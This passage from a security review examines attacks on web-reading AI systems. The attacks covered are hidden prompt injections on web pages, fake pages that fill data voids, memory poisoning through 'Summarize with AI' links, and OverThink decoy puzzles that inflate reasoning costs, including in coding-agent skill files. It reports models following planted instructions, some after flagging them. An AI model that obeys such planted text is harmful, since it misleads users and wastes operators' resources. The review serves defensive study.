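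More than half of the matches were therefore false positives. The phrases used in attacks also appear in software documentation and in tutorials, news stories and research papers about prompt injection. Unit 42's article contains many of these phrases, and it opens with a benign instruction for AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not follow them.

To separate real instructions from discussions of them, Khodayari and colleagues grouped similar matches and had two reviewers inspect the groups, and individual pages where necessary. The reviewers judged whether the text functioned as an instruction to an automated system or only described such an instruction. The team then cross-checked 200 entries from each reviewer's share. They accepted every match in an HTTP header as genuine without inspection, on the assumption, which seems safe, that such phrases have no normal use there.

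Google first searched for known phrases, then used its Gemini model to judge whether the suspicious text belonged to the surrounding article, and finally had people review what was left. It has not published how many instructions it found, which limits the use of its best-known result, a 32% rise in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026. A 32% rise from 100 to 132 could more easily be random variation than one from 10,000 to 13,200. Two snapshots three months apart are also weak evidence of a trend.

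Khodayari and colleagues checked the Internet Archive for older copies of the pages in their sample. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained a planted instruction, so the text often stays up for a long time. These data can't be used to measure how fast the practice is growing, because the sample leaves out pages whose owners had removed their instructions before October 2025.

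Khodayari and colleagues also report a larger total of 15,387 instructions on 2,042 hosts. The additional instructions come from Censys and Shodan, search engines for machines connected to the internet. The researchers searched both for pages that matched their phrases, so the results provide more examples of what people plant but can't be used to estimate how rare planted instructions are.

In the combined collection, 8,894 hidden instructions were meant to disrupt the system that read them, usually by making it produce nonsense. There were 4,093 that told AI systems not to use personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 that were meant to expose AI visitors, for instance by asking them to include a particular word in a form. A further aim, found in 1,521 instructions, was to promote a product, a website or a job applicant. Only 13 were intended to extract secrets. Some instructions had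 more than one purpose, so these categories overlap.

Website operators had planted 81% of the instructions in the Common Crawl sample, while ordinary users had planted fewer than 2%, in comments and posts. Many operators therefore see the AI system as an unwanted visitor that collects their pages without permission. Whether the system's user is a victim depends on what the system was doing on the site.

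Google found a similar mixture of pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away. Some site owners only wanted AI summaries to include helpful context. The instructions Google classed as malicious included attempts to steal data or delete the files on a user's computer, but most seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual website authors. Google didn't see significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

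Researchers disagree about how organised the practice is. In Khodayari and colleagues' collection, 54 templates account for 95% of the instructions. Forcepoint, another security company, found the same wording on different sites and took it as a sign of organised tooling, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. The shared wording could equally come from people copying a sentence online. One template, which tells a model to repeat a fixed text indefinitely, appears on 1,018 hosts, and one unusual header appears on 1,017. If those are nearly all the same hosts, a single operator or software package may have produced more than a thousand of the instructions.

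Unit 42 instead used data collected by its company's security products. Disruption was again the most common aim, with 28.6% of cases trying to produce irrelevant output. Another 14.2% tried to destroy data and 9.5% tried to get past content moderation. The text was in plain view in 37.8% of cases, whereas Khodayari and colleagues found that about 87% of the instructions they collected were not visible to people. The difference is partly because more than half of theirs were in HTTP headers, which are never visible.

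All of these published counts are minimums because they miss a lot. Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or block crawlers, so most social media is absent, and Google has left social media for a separate study. Searches for known phrases miss new wordings, and Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed instructions in other languages and didn't look for instructions inside images. A site owner could also show the planted text only to AI agents and give Common Crawl a clean page. An email like the one in EchoLeak would never appear in a web archive.

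### How often models follow it

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models obey the planted instructions the researchers had found. They picked 100 different instructions at random, each on its own page, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs: plain text, HTML code, the server's complete response including headers, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. The researchers read every answer to see whether the model had followed the instruction and whether it had pointed the instruction out.

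| Models | Runs | Followed the instruction | Pointed it out | Failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, open | 1,200 | 50 (4.2%) | 4.8% | 16.2% |
| Medium, open | 2,000 | 12 (0.6%) | 20.7% | 14.2% |
| Large, open | 1,200 | 14 (1.2%) | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Closed-source | 800 | 5 (0.6%) | 25.1% | 3.9% |

Over all the runs, the models followed the planted text 81 times, or 1.6% of the time. The rate varied widely with the form of the page, from 3.9% on plain text to 1.1% on HTML and on snapshots and 0.2% on complete responses. Small models given plain text had the highest rate, 8.0%, while the other groups' rates on plain text were between 2.4% and 3.4%. The researchers attribute the difference between forms to clues that the text was hidden, such as a style setting that makes it invisible. Plain text loses these clues, so the planted sentence looks like any other part of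 the page.

They also warn against treating low rates on the longer forms as evidence of resistance. About a fifth of the runs on HTML and a quarter of those on complete responses failed because the page was too long for the model. Excluding these runs raises the rates only to about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for complete responses, still well below the rate for plain text. The true gap may be somewhat smaller, since the failures most affected small models, which follow planted text most often.

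The test could also understate how often models obey hidden instructions, because stripping a page to plain text removes its HTTP headers and the comments in its code. Any of the 100 instructions in those places would never reach the model in the plain-text runs, and so would count as harmless.

Recognising an attack also didn't always protect a model. In six cases, a model warned about the planted instruction and followed it anyway, in one case by switching to German.

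The closed-source figure is the best available evidence on commercial models, but it is weak. It comes from 800 runs, at 400 per model, so it covers only two models, and five successes are too few to say whether those models are safer than the medium-sized open ones. Developers have released newer models since the paper appeared in April 2026, and these could do better or worse.

The researchers tested instructions found on the web, most of them crude and written without a particular system in mind. A determined attacker will write for the target, as the researchers who found EchoLeak did when they studied Copilot's protections one by one until they had a message that got past all of them. An average over random web pages gives little idea of how often such an effort succeeds.

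Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each planted instruction had an independent 0.6% chance of working, a page with 24 attempts, like the one Unit 42 found, would have about a 13% chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure could be very different, because a model that ignores one version of a message will probably ignore a similar one.

A count of planted instructions is therefore a poor measure of successful attacks. For a success, an AI system has to read the page, its software has to pass on the text, the model has to follow it, and the system needs permission to do what the attacker wants. The number of harmful actions is roughly

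harmful actions = readings × share that receive the text × share that follow it × share with the necessary permission.

In a hypothetical example, AI systems read a page containing a hidden demand for payment 10,000 times. They receive the hidden text in half of those reads and follow it in 1% of those cases, or 50 times. If one in fifty of those systems can make payments, the attacker gets one payment. A scan of the web would count this page once, whether or not any AI system had ever visited it.

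Unit 42's severity ratings have the same limitation. It gave a critical rating to a one-line hidden instruction for AI systems to delete their databases, although the line can only do damage if a system with access to a database reads and obeys it. Unit 42 says it grades attacks by the attackers' intentions because defenders have little information about which attacks succeed. AI systems' permissions could change the result far more than the number of planted instructions does. In the invented example, if every system could make payments, the same page would bring in 50 payments.

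## False and irrelevant content that misleads without giving orders

Planted text can also mislead an assistant without giving it instructions. Someone who plants a false statement doesn't need the model to disobey anyone, because the model's task is to answer from the pages it retrieves.

This works best on subjects that few people have written about. One false page changes little in an answer about the French Revolution, because the software can find thousands of others that broadly agree. But if someone asks about a product name that a seller invented last week, it may find only the seller's website and a forum post. Researchers call such a gap in coverage a data void. A person using an ordinary search engine could see how few sources there were. An assistant turns the same results into a fluent paragraph that can look as well supported as its answer about the French Revolution.

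### One page on an obscure subject

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain described publishing a page on his own website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, with himself first. The page credited him with 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota contest that never took place, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. Within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries were repeating the ranking as fact, Germain says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it, though it may not have picked up the page yet.

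When Gizmodo later asked Google the question, the summary's answer was that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT listed hypothetical champions and, when pressed, called Germain's title misinformation. The companies may have corrected these answers by hand, or the many articles about the hoax may have started to compete with it as sources. Germain had also invented some hula-hooping champions in the traffic police, and when his interviewer searched for them during the recording, Google's summary described two.

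Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take Germain's title with a page about a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot still named him. Germain guesses that more pages mentioned his claim by then, including his own BBC article, which repeated it to explain that it was false. If he is right, debunking a claim can make it more prominent in search results.

Companies use the same method to sell things. Gizmodo lists several of Germain's examples, including a brand of cannabis gummies that got AI systems to falsely describe its products as "free from side effects". Answers about the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey came directly from press releases promoting the clinics.

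In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) measured how often a single page is enough to mislead a web-searching LLM. They invented 56 harmless falsehoods, such as a claim that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red, and used ChatGPT to check that the web had little or nothing on them. They then generated and published one web page for each falsehood, with invented studies and experts. Afterwards, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro short questions about the claims in a neutral, excited or sceptical tone.

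The planted content, or at least a link to it, appeared in 31% of the tests. The rate was 42.3% for the 41 pages that the researchers had put either on an established site or on new sites whose pages they submitted to Google by hand. This implies that the other 15 pages, on new sites that nobody had submitted, almost never appeared, presumably because the search engines hadn't found them. Submitting a page is free, so this is a low barrier.

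The chatbots cited or used planted content only slightly less often when the user asked a sceptical question, although the study was too small to rule out modest effects of tone or of the choice of chatbot. They attached a warning to 26.8% of the planted content they cited or used, so in roughly 22% of all tests the user would have received planted content with no warning.

These rates don't apply to ordinary questions, because the researchers chose subjects without competing pages and put the invented terms in their questions. A real attacker would also have to get people to ask about those terms, for instance by praising a made-up supplement in a parents' forum and urging everyone to look it up. One of the 56 pages was about the heavily reported Epstein files, and it succeeded in only 11.1% of its tests. One page is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with other coverage crowding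 out a planted claim.

Guerra and colleagues also analysed which pages ChatGPT retrieves in general, and found that it favoured pages with precise technical terms and statistics over pages stuffed with repeated keywords. Such details usually come with better sources, but someone inventing a study can also invent statistics for it.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

Researchers disagree about whether Russian propagandists have misled AI systems with false content on a large scale. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites unrelated to the newspaper, published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). The sites seem to have few readers. The Decoder found that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian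 networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the American Sunlight Project, a research group, says the sites may be intended for AI systems instead, a tactic it calls "LLM grooming".

Sadeghi and Blachez work for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard questioned ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread, and reported in March 2025 that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods 33% of the time. According to The Decoder, 48.2% of the answers identified the story as disinformation and 18.2% were inconclusive.

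Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times each in Manchester and four times each in Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5%, supported the false claim. Another measure was whether an answer cited a Pravda site, which 34 answers did, and this depended on how obscure the question was:

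| Type of question | Answers | Cited a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims that major media had debunked | 96 | 0 |
| Questions taken from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 (8.8%) |
| Obscure claims found only in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

The researchers attribute the citations to data voids, because the network turned up only where reliable sources were missing. If it had trained chatbots to favour its version of events, they argue, it should have turned up in answers to all kinds of questions. Most of the 34 answers didn't endorse the claim. Four used a Pravda link to support it, while about two thirds of the rest cautioned that the claim was unverified or tied it to known disinformation. The others presented the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports", which is still useful to a propagandist.

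Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for publishing neither its full set of questions nor its rules for sorting the answers, and for choosing obscure questions. Both criticisms are fair. They also accuse it of counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation among those that repeated it, but NewsGuard gives a separate figure for flagged answers, which makes this accusation less convincing. NewsGuard may still have sorted individual answers wrongly, but outsiders can't check without the rules.

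Their own data suggest that a lack of sources is only part of the explanation. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 citations and Grok the other six, while ChatGPT and Gemini never cited a Pravda site, although all four faced the same gaps. So the way a product searches and ranks its sources must matter a good deal. Gemini still gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. It could have taken those falsehoods from other websites or its training data, or made them up, and counting citations can't show which.

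A data void does not rule out manipulation either. Lawfare blames both missing coverage and deliberate seeding, and that view fits the evidence best. Alyukov and colleagues point out that the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media cover the subject, whereas an operation aimed at gaps would concentrate on obscure topics. That is a reasonable argument about what the network's owners intend, but anyone who publishes millions of articles will fill some gaps by accident, and the experiment with the 56 planted pages shows that filling them on purpose works.

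*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports a later test in which four chatbots were asked about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Almost a fifth of the answers cited Russian state-attributed sources. This figure isn't comparable with NewsGuard's 33%, because it includes sources outside the Pravda network and counts citations whether or not the answer repeated the source's claims. Ridl, a website about Russian affairs, interprets the report as support for the data-void explanation, because the chatbots gave far more pro-Kremlin links when asked about NATO or peace talks than when asked about refugees.

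Chatbots can retrieve propaganda from the web, but it could also enter the training data of future models, where an operator can't block it by blacklisting a website. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council research group DFRLab, found that the Common Crawl archive, which many developers train on, held about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab couldn't test whether models had absorbed these pages, because the training data of the large open model it used ended in December 2023. That model reproduced an older article from the Russian state outlet RT almost word for word, but nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 pages in the archive. DFRLab says the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future models, but its results show that a page can be in the archive without leaving a detectable trace in a model.

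### Claims stored in an assistant's memory

Many assistants now keep a memory between conversations. If someone else's claim gets into that memory, it can influence answers weeks later, after the user has forgotten the page it came from.

Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to do this with buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking a button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft's researchers looked at links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 such prompts from 31 companies, in fields including finance, health and law. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools that generate the buttons are available online.

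These prompts do contain a command, but it only has to work once. After that, the assistant's memory contains an ordinary statement that a certain company is trustworthy. The command also arrives as the user's own message, so a safeguard that treats only retrieved pages as untrusted wouldn't apply to it.

Microsoft counted attempts but does not report how often they succeeded. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot. Microsoft sells the security software it recommends for finding these links, so it has some reason to stress the danger. But the sellers of the tools promise to help websites "build presence in AI memory", which supports Microsoft's account of what the companies wanted.

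If an agent saves what it reads, false content can enter its memory without anyone clicking a button. *Beyond Prompt Injection*, a proof of concept by Faizan from Forcepoint, describes a travel assistant that visits a page of travel advice with hidden text at the bottom. The text names a fake company as the official provider for emergency bookings. The assistant stores this, and when the user's flight is cancelled a month later, it recommends the fake company.

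Faizan simulated the attack and tested no real product. His short program contains no language model. It searches the page for phrases he knew were there, saves any matches and prints them when it receives a question. The attack could hardly fail, so the program only illustrates the sequence of events.

Palo Alto Networks Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* showed that hidden instructions could poison an agent's long-term memory. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* cites an earlier attack called MINJA, whose developers planted false records in more than 95% of attempts and got the result they wanted in more than 70%. They tested it on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, which newer models have since replaced. According to a later paper, the conditions were idealised and researchers have hardly studied such attacks in realistic deployments.

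### Irrelevant sentences

Even a true statement that is irrelevant to the question can worsen a model's answer, because the model computes its answer from everything in its context.

Rajeev and colleagues exploited this in 2025 with CatAttack. They used an automated search on a relatively cheap model, DeepSeek V3, to find short sentences that made it get mathematics problems wrong, such as a remark about how much cats sleep. Adding these sentences to otherwise unchanged problems more than tripled the chance of a wrong answer from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and a smaller model trained on R1's output.

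The damage depends on how often the model was wrong to begin with. If a model normally fails on 2% of problems and its error rate triples, it still gets 94% right. That would matter little to a student checking homework but a great deal to a company that runs thousands of unchecked calculations a day. DeepSeek released both target models in January 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

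### Why a search for commands isn't enough

A filter that looks for commands would miss Germain's page, which listed names and numbers like any sports report. Nothing in its wording showed that the contest was imaginary. To reject the page, a filter would need evidence that the contest never happened, and in a data void nobody has published any. The remark about cats is even harder to filter out because it is true and harmless. Software that removed whatever seemed irrelevant would sometimes delete a detail needed for the answer.

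The memory attacks are easier to catch at first. Every prompt that Microsoft found contained wording such as "remember" or "in future conversations", and Microsoft advises companies to search their email for links that contain it. Faizan likewise suggests treating such phrases as a warning sign before an agent saves anything. Once the claim is in memory, though, the command to remember it may no longer be there. An attacker could also leave out the command and just state that a company is the official provider, hoping the agent will save the statement because it looks useful.

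### Where promotion becomes deception

Writing a clear product page that assistants can find is ordinary marketing, but many companies also publish rankings of the best products in their field with their own at the top. In Scientific American, Germain cites a study which found that ChatGPT drew on a list of this kind in about 44% of cases when someone asked for the best of something. Someone who visits the company's site can see who wrote the ranking and discount it. If an assistant repeats the ranking without making the author clear, it can mislead users even if the company wrote nothing false, and the assistant's developer is then partly at fault.

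The claim that the gummies have no side effects is deceptive wherever it appears, because it is false and could harm someone who relies on it. The memory links are deceptive because the visitor clicked a button for a summary and never agreed to a lasting recommendation, even though the company may sincerely consider itself a trusted source. Microsoft compares this with adware, software that keeps showing people advertisements they didn't ask for. Very few people would click a button labelled "Tell my assistant to recommend this company", but it would be ordinary promotion.

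## Inputs that make a single request expensive

An attacker can waste a model's computation without changing its answer. Leaving the answer unchanged may help the attacker avoid notice, because users complain about wrong answers but seldom see how much computation an answer used.

### Sponge examples

Research on such attacks predates today's chatbots. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) crafted inputs to make neural networks use as much energy and time as possible. These inputs raised the energy use of established vision and language models by a factor of 10 to 200. Designers of AI hardware had concentrated on the average input, which left systems vulnerable to inputs far from average.

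For any one picture, many of the artificial neurons in an image classifier output zero, and some hardware saves energy by skipping multiplications that involve those zeros. A sponge image makes more neurons output nonzero values, so the hardware skips fewer multiplications and uses more energy. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) describes two ways to make one. An attacker who can only query the model can evolve a pool of random images towards higher energy use, while one who has the model's parameters can calculate which changes will increase it. The paper also derives simpler attacks from images with uniform surfaces, which work about as well and take a fraction of the computing time.

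With text, the attack exploited the fact that two inputs of the same size can need very different amounts of work (*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, 2020). *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) puts the increase at roughly 30 times for language models whose internals the researchers could inspect. On a commercial translation service, one input raised the response time from about a millisecond to several seconds, an increase that *Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) puts at up to 6,000 times.

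### From energy to length

The text attack, which packed many tokens into one input, works poorly on current chatbots. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *ThinkTrap* that it exploited models with separate parts for reading text and writing output. Most chatbots now use a single network for both, so attackers have turned to making the model write more.

This works because the model processes the whole input in one pass but needs a separate pass for each token it writes, as Li and colleagues explain. The server must also keep intermediate results for the whole text in memory until the answer is finished, which can slow down other users' requests.

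Some attackers have tried to keep the end marker from appearing so that the model writes until it reaches its length limit. Dong and colleagues' Engorgio attack searches for prompts that make the marker unlikely, but the search requires the probability of each token, which popular commercial services usually don't disclose. An attacker can also ask for a very long answer, but anyone who sees ten thousand words in reply to a simple question will know something is wrong.

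Reasoning models made these attacks much easier to hide, because an attacker can lengthen reasoning that users often can't see. *OVERTHINK* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison in which reasoning models used more than seven times as many tokens as other models for the same task.

### A puzzle inside a web page

Kumar and colleagues published the OverThink attack in February 2025 and have since extended it to newer models and coding agents. The attacker plants a decoy task, such as a logic puzzle, in a page that someone else's AI system will retrieve. When a user asks the system an ordinary question, the model works through the puzzle in its hidden reasoning before it answers. The user gets a correct answer, perhaps after a longer wait.

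As in other indirect prompt injection, the attacker needs to control something the system reads, such as a web page or a code repository. The attacker also needs to send test queries to the same model or a similar one, but doesn't need its parameters or any contact with the victim's service. Kumar and colleagues assume that the operator pays, so the user has no financial reason to notice the attack.

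The attacker's aim has two parts. Let *q* be the user's question, *z* the retrieved text, and *R*(*q*, *z*) the number of reasoning tokens the model then produces. In simplified form, the attacker looks for the text *z* that does the following:

maximise the average of *R*(*q*, *z*), while the answer stays about the same as with the original text.

The formula uses an average because the length of a model's reasoning can vary on the same input. The condition about the answer separates OverThink from CatAttack, which added irrelevant sentences that made models give wrong answers. Kumar and colleagues found that CatAttack raised the reasoning model o1's reasoning from 920 to 1,610 tokens, while their own attack, OverThink, raised it to 13,500.

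This aim also makes some established search methods unsuitable. Someone looking for a jailbreak can often specify the words the model should produce and measure how close each attempt comes. An attacker who only wants the reasoning to be long, whatever it contains, has no such target. The researchers therefore started with a kind of puzzle that already required a lot of computation, used a language model to generate variants, and kept those that required the most.

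The answer also must not include the puzzle's solution. Some versions failed at this point. In one, the model reasoned that combining a calculation with a murder mystery was inappropriate, and it answered from the story alone.

### Why a Sudoku costs more than an Olympiad problem

A decoy problem that people find difficult doesn't necessarily make a model use more reasoning tokens. Kumar and colleagues gave several kinds of problem to the reasoning models o1, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Sudoku puzzles took an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens, compared with 8,923 for problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians, and 1,464 for a group of problems labelled "Quantum".

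The researchers think the difference depends on whether the model can check its steps. In a Sudoku, it can test each number against its row, column and box. If a number doesn't fit, the model can go back to the last step that worked and try again. Checking and retrying both add tokens. In an Olympiad-level proof, the model may be unable to tell whether a step is right, so it has less reason to go back and explore alternatives.

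They offer this as a hypothesis. The averages are consistent with it but don't rule out a simpler explanation, that a Sudoku has dozens of cells and the model has to deal with each one. The ranking also varied between models. DeepSeek-R1 used more tokens on the Olympiad problems (12,595) than on abstract pattern puzzles from a test called ARC (9,452), while o1 used less than half as many on the Olympiad problems as on ARC.

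For most of their experiments, the researchers chose a Markov decision process problem, in which the model is given a set of situations and rewards and must calculate how much reward to expect in the long run. The problem took 14,932 tokens on average and consists of many small calculations that a model can check.

### The size of the effect

In their largest test, Kumar and colleagues planted the same general-purpose decoy in material for nine models. They used three sets of questions. SQuAD asks about short Wikipedia passages, FreshQA asks factual questions that come with much longer Wikipedia text, and MuSR contains puzzles, such as murder mysteries, that require combining clues from a story.

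The biggest increase was on SQuAD, where o1 went from 160 reasoning tokens to 7,440, or 46 times as many. On FreshQA it went from 570 to 7,150, or 13 times as many. Across all the sets of questions, the decoy added roughly 6,400 to 7,300 tokens to o1's reasoning, and the multiple was highest on SQuAD because those questions normally need so little reasoning. The number of added tokens is therefore a better guide than the multiple for an operator's budget.

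Some models used few extra tokens. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning grew from 380 to 710 tokens on the murder mysteries and from 440 to 600 on a task about assigning people to teams, although it grew twentyfold on SQuAD.

The answers usually stayed about as accurate as before. On FreshQA, o1's accuracy rose from 91% to 95% and GPT-5's fell from 84% to 80%, changes that could easily be chance. But the condition about unchanged answers didn't always hold, as Claude 3.7's accuracy on the murder mysteries dropped from 80% to 66%. The 150 MuSR questions covered three tasks, so if each task had 50, the drop amounts to seven questions.

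An attacker who knows which page the service will read can also tailor the puzzle to the page's subject. In a smaller test with GPT-5 on FreshQA, a general-purpose puzzle raised reasoning to 3,600 tokens, and one written for the page raised it to 13,600. Automated search increased these figures to 11,900 and 15,500. The version that used the most reasoning tokens was also more likely to leave traces of the puzzle in the answers, so an attacker may have to accept a smaller effect to avoid discovery. In that version, the score for keeping to the user's question fell from 100% to 90% for GPT-5 and to 80% for DeepSeek-R1.

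A decoy made for one model can also work on another. Text optimised on o1 increased DeepSeek-R1's reasoning twelvefold, slightly more than text optimised on DeepSeek-R1 itself. Text optimised on the smaller o1-mini worked less well on o1, increasing its reasoning 2.9-fold. An attacker without access to the victim's model could therefore optimise a decoy on a different one, though its effect would be uncertain.

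### What it does to a bill

One of the FreshQA questions asks in what year the first human landed on Mars. With the original article, the model used 384 reasoning tokens to answer that no one has landed there. When the article contained a decoy, the model used 10,624 tokens and gave the same answer.

At a price of $10 per million output tokens, the reasoning for one such question costs $0.00384 without the decoy and $0.10624 with it. For 100,000 questions the operator pays

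without the decoy: 100,000 × 384 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $384

with the decoy: 100,000 × 10,624 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $10,624.

The calculation leaves out the input and the visible answer, which hardly change. In the test of nine models, the decoy added about 330 tokens to a FreshQA input of more than 7,000.

The Mars question is an unusually expensive example. In the large test, GPT-5 averaged 560 tokens on FreshQA without the decoy and 3,610 with it, so 100,000 questions at those averages would cost $3,610 instead of $560.

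The damage also depends on how often users' questions lead a service to retrieve the page. A hundred retrievals of the article about Mars would cost the operator about $10. To do serious harm, an attacker would need a page that AI systems retrieve very often, and the owners or editors of popular pages are more likely to notice a strange puzzle.

Operators can set some models to reason less, which reduces the waste but doesn't eliminate it. The decoy raised o1's reasoning from 350 tokens to 4,940 at the low setting and from 810 to 10,180 at the high setting. An attacked question used about half as many reasoning tokens at the low setting as at the high one, but still about 14 times as many as a normal question at the low setting.

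### Coding agents

Coding agents read a lot of material written by strangers, because programmers build on one another's work. Kumar and colleagues planted decoys in three places: the README file that introduces a project, the program code, and skill files, which teach an agent how to do a particular kind of task. They tested three agents on small jobs, such as writing a blackjack game, with 30 poisoned examples for each place.

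Skill files had the largest effect on all three agents:

| Agent and model | Reasoning tokens, normal | Reasoning tokens, poisoned skill file | Output tokens, normal | Output tokens, poisoned skill file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 186 | 795 (4.3×) | 2,657 | 9,929 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.5) | 225 | 622 (2.8×) | 2,495 | 10,545 |
| OpenCode (Kimi K2.6) | 722 | 9,175 (12.7×) | 182 | 389 |

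The paper's abstract gives an increase of up to 17 times for coding agents, but the largest average in the paper's results is 12.7 times, for OpenCode. A README file raised OpenCode's reasoning almost as much, by 12.1 times, but Claude Code's by only 1.4 times. Every finished program passed its tests, so a programmer who checked only the result would have found nothing wrong.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that Claude Code is more robust on average. That is true of its reasoning tokens, but with a poisoned skill file it produced more than 10,000 output tokens, four times its normal amount and more than OpenCode's reasoning and output combined. This is probably because an agent can solve a puzzle by writing a program. The researchers found that agents created extra files to work out the decoys, and those files count as output. Anyone comparing agents by their hidden reasoning alone would miss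 most of the extra tokens for Codex and Claude Code.

The victim here may instead be the user, because programmers who use agents often have a usage limit or pay for the tokens themselves. The researchers point out that someone whose allowance runs out mid-task may pay for an incomplete or empty answer.

Decoys in pictures increased reasoning less. The researchers added distracting details, such as facts about cats in Swahili, to photographs of everyday things and asked simple questions about the subject of each photograph. Reasoning rose by 2.7 times in Kimi K2.6, 2.2 times in GPT-5 and 1.5 times in Sonnet 5. They used only 15 altered pictures.

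### Whether newer models waste more

Kumar and colleagues argue that newer models are more vulnerable. With the same general-purpose decoy on FreshQA, OpenAI's o3-mini (released January 2025) used 2,180 reasoning tokens and GPT-5 (August 2025) used 3,610. The paper's text gives this increase as 1.3 times, but these numbers work out to about 1.7. Both models used 560 tokens without the decoy, so the difference comes from the attack. Among Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 used 1,710 tokens under attack and Fable 5 (June 2026) used 3,900, or 2.3 times as many.

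Higher prices make the difference larger. The paper gives prices of $4.40 per million tokens for o3-mini and $10 for GPT-5, so the reasoning for an attacked question cost about one cent with o3-mini and 3.6 cents with GPT-5.

The evidence for a general trend is weak because it depends on which model the comparison starts with. OpenAI's o1, which is older than o3-mini, used 7,150 tokens in the same test, twice as many as GPT-5, so starting with o1 would suggest that OpenAI's models had improved. A small model like o3-mini is also an odd baseline for a flagship like GPT-5. The results do show that models released up to the middle of 2026 still worked on irrelevant puzzles.

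### The defences in the paper

The researchers first tried Llama Guard, Lakera and GA Guard, which are guard models, or separate classifiers meant to block unsafe inputs. None flagged the general-purpose decoy, although it is the easier version to recognise. Guard models typically check for forbidden content or signs of a jailbreak, and a calculation about rewards contains neither. The researchers concede that a defence built to detect out-of-place puzzles could catch this version.

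They then tried two ways of changing the retrieved text before the reasoning model saw it. In filtering, another model (GPT-4o) kept only what seemed relevant to the user's question. In paraphrasing, the text was replaced by a reworded version, in the hope that the puzzle would lose its structure while the useful facts survived. These are the results on MuSR:

| Defence | Decoy | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
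|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 540 | 60% |
| None | General-purpose | 3,710 | 100% |
| Filtering | General-purpose | 3,030 | 0% |
| Filtering | Written for the page | 450 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | General-purpose | 250 | 50% |
| Paraphrasing | Written for the page | 820 | 40% |

Filtering failed against the general-purpose decoy. The model still did most of the extra reasoning and got every question wrong. The filter may have kept the puzzle and removed the story because the planted text presents the puzzle as essential to the question. Against the decoy written for the page, filtering eliminated the extra reasoning but halved accuracy to 30%, though the paper's text gives the figure as 40%. The attacker had tied the puzzle so closely to the facts that removing one damaged the other.

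Paraphrasing worked better. It removed the extra reasoning caused by the general-purpose decoy and limited the increase to about 1.5 times for the other decoy, but accuracy fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. An operator might accept that loss during an attack, but probably not for every page in normal operation.

These figures are too uncertain to use for choosing a defence. The 100% accuracy for an undefended model under attack is hard to believe, since an irrelevant calculation shouldn't help the model solve a mystery that it otherwise gets wrong 40% of the time. The results don't include filtering or paraphrasing of clean pages, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the defence itself. Each defence also needs a second model to read the whole page. The comparison leaves out this extra computation, which could be noticeable on a long page even when there is no attack.

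### Typed prompts, broken problems and road signs

Other researchers have found ways to lengthen a model's output without planting anything in a page. In ThinkTrap (December 2025), Li and colleagues searched for short prompts that make a model write almost endlessly. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues described an attack that turns ordinary mathematics problems into ones that don't make sense. In July 2026, in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, Han, Wu and Chen used signs to slow down models that make decisions from a robot's camera.

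| Attack | What the attacker needs | Largest effect | What people could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OverThink (Kumar and colleagues) | Control of a page or file that the system reads, and test queries to that model or a similar one | 46 times the reasoning tokens | A puzzle in the source, but usually a normal answer |
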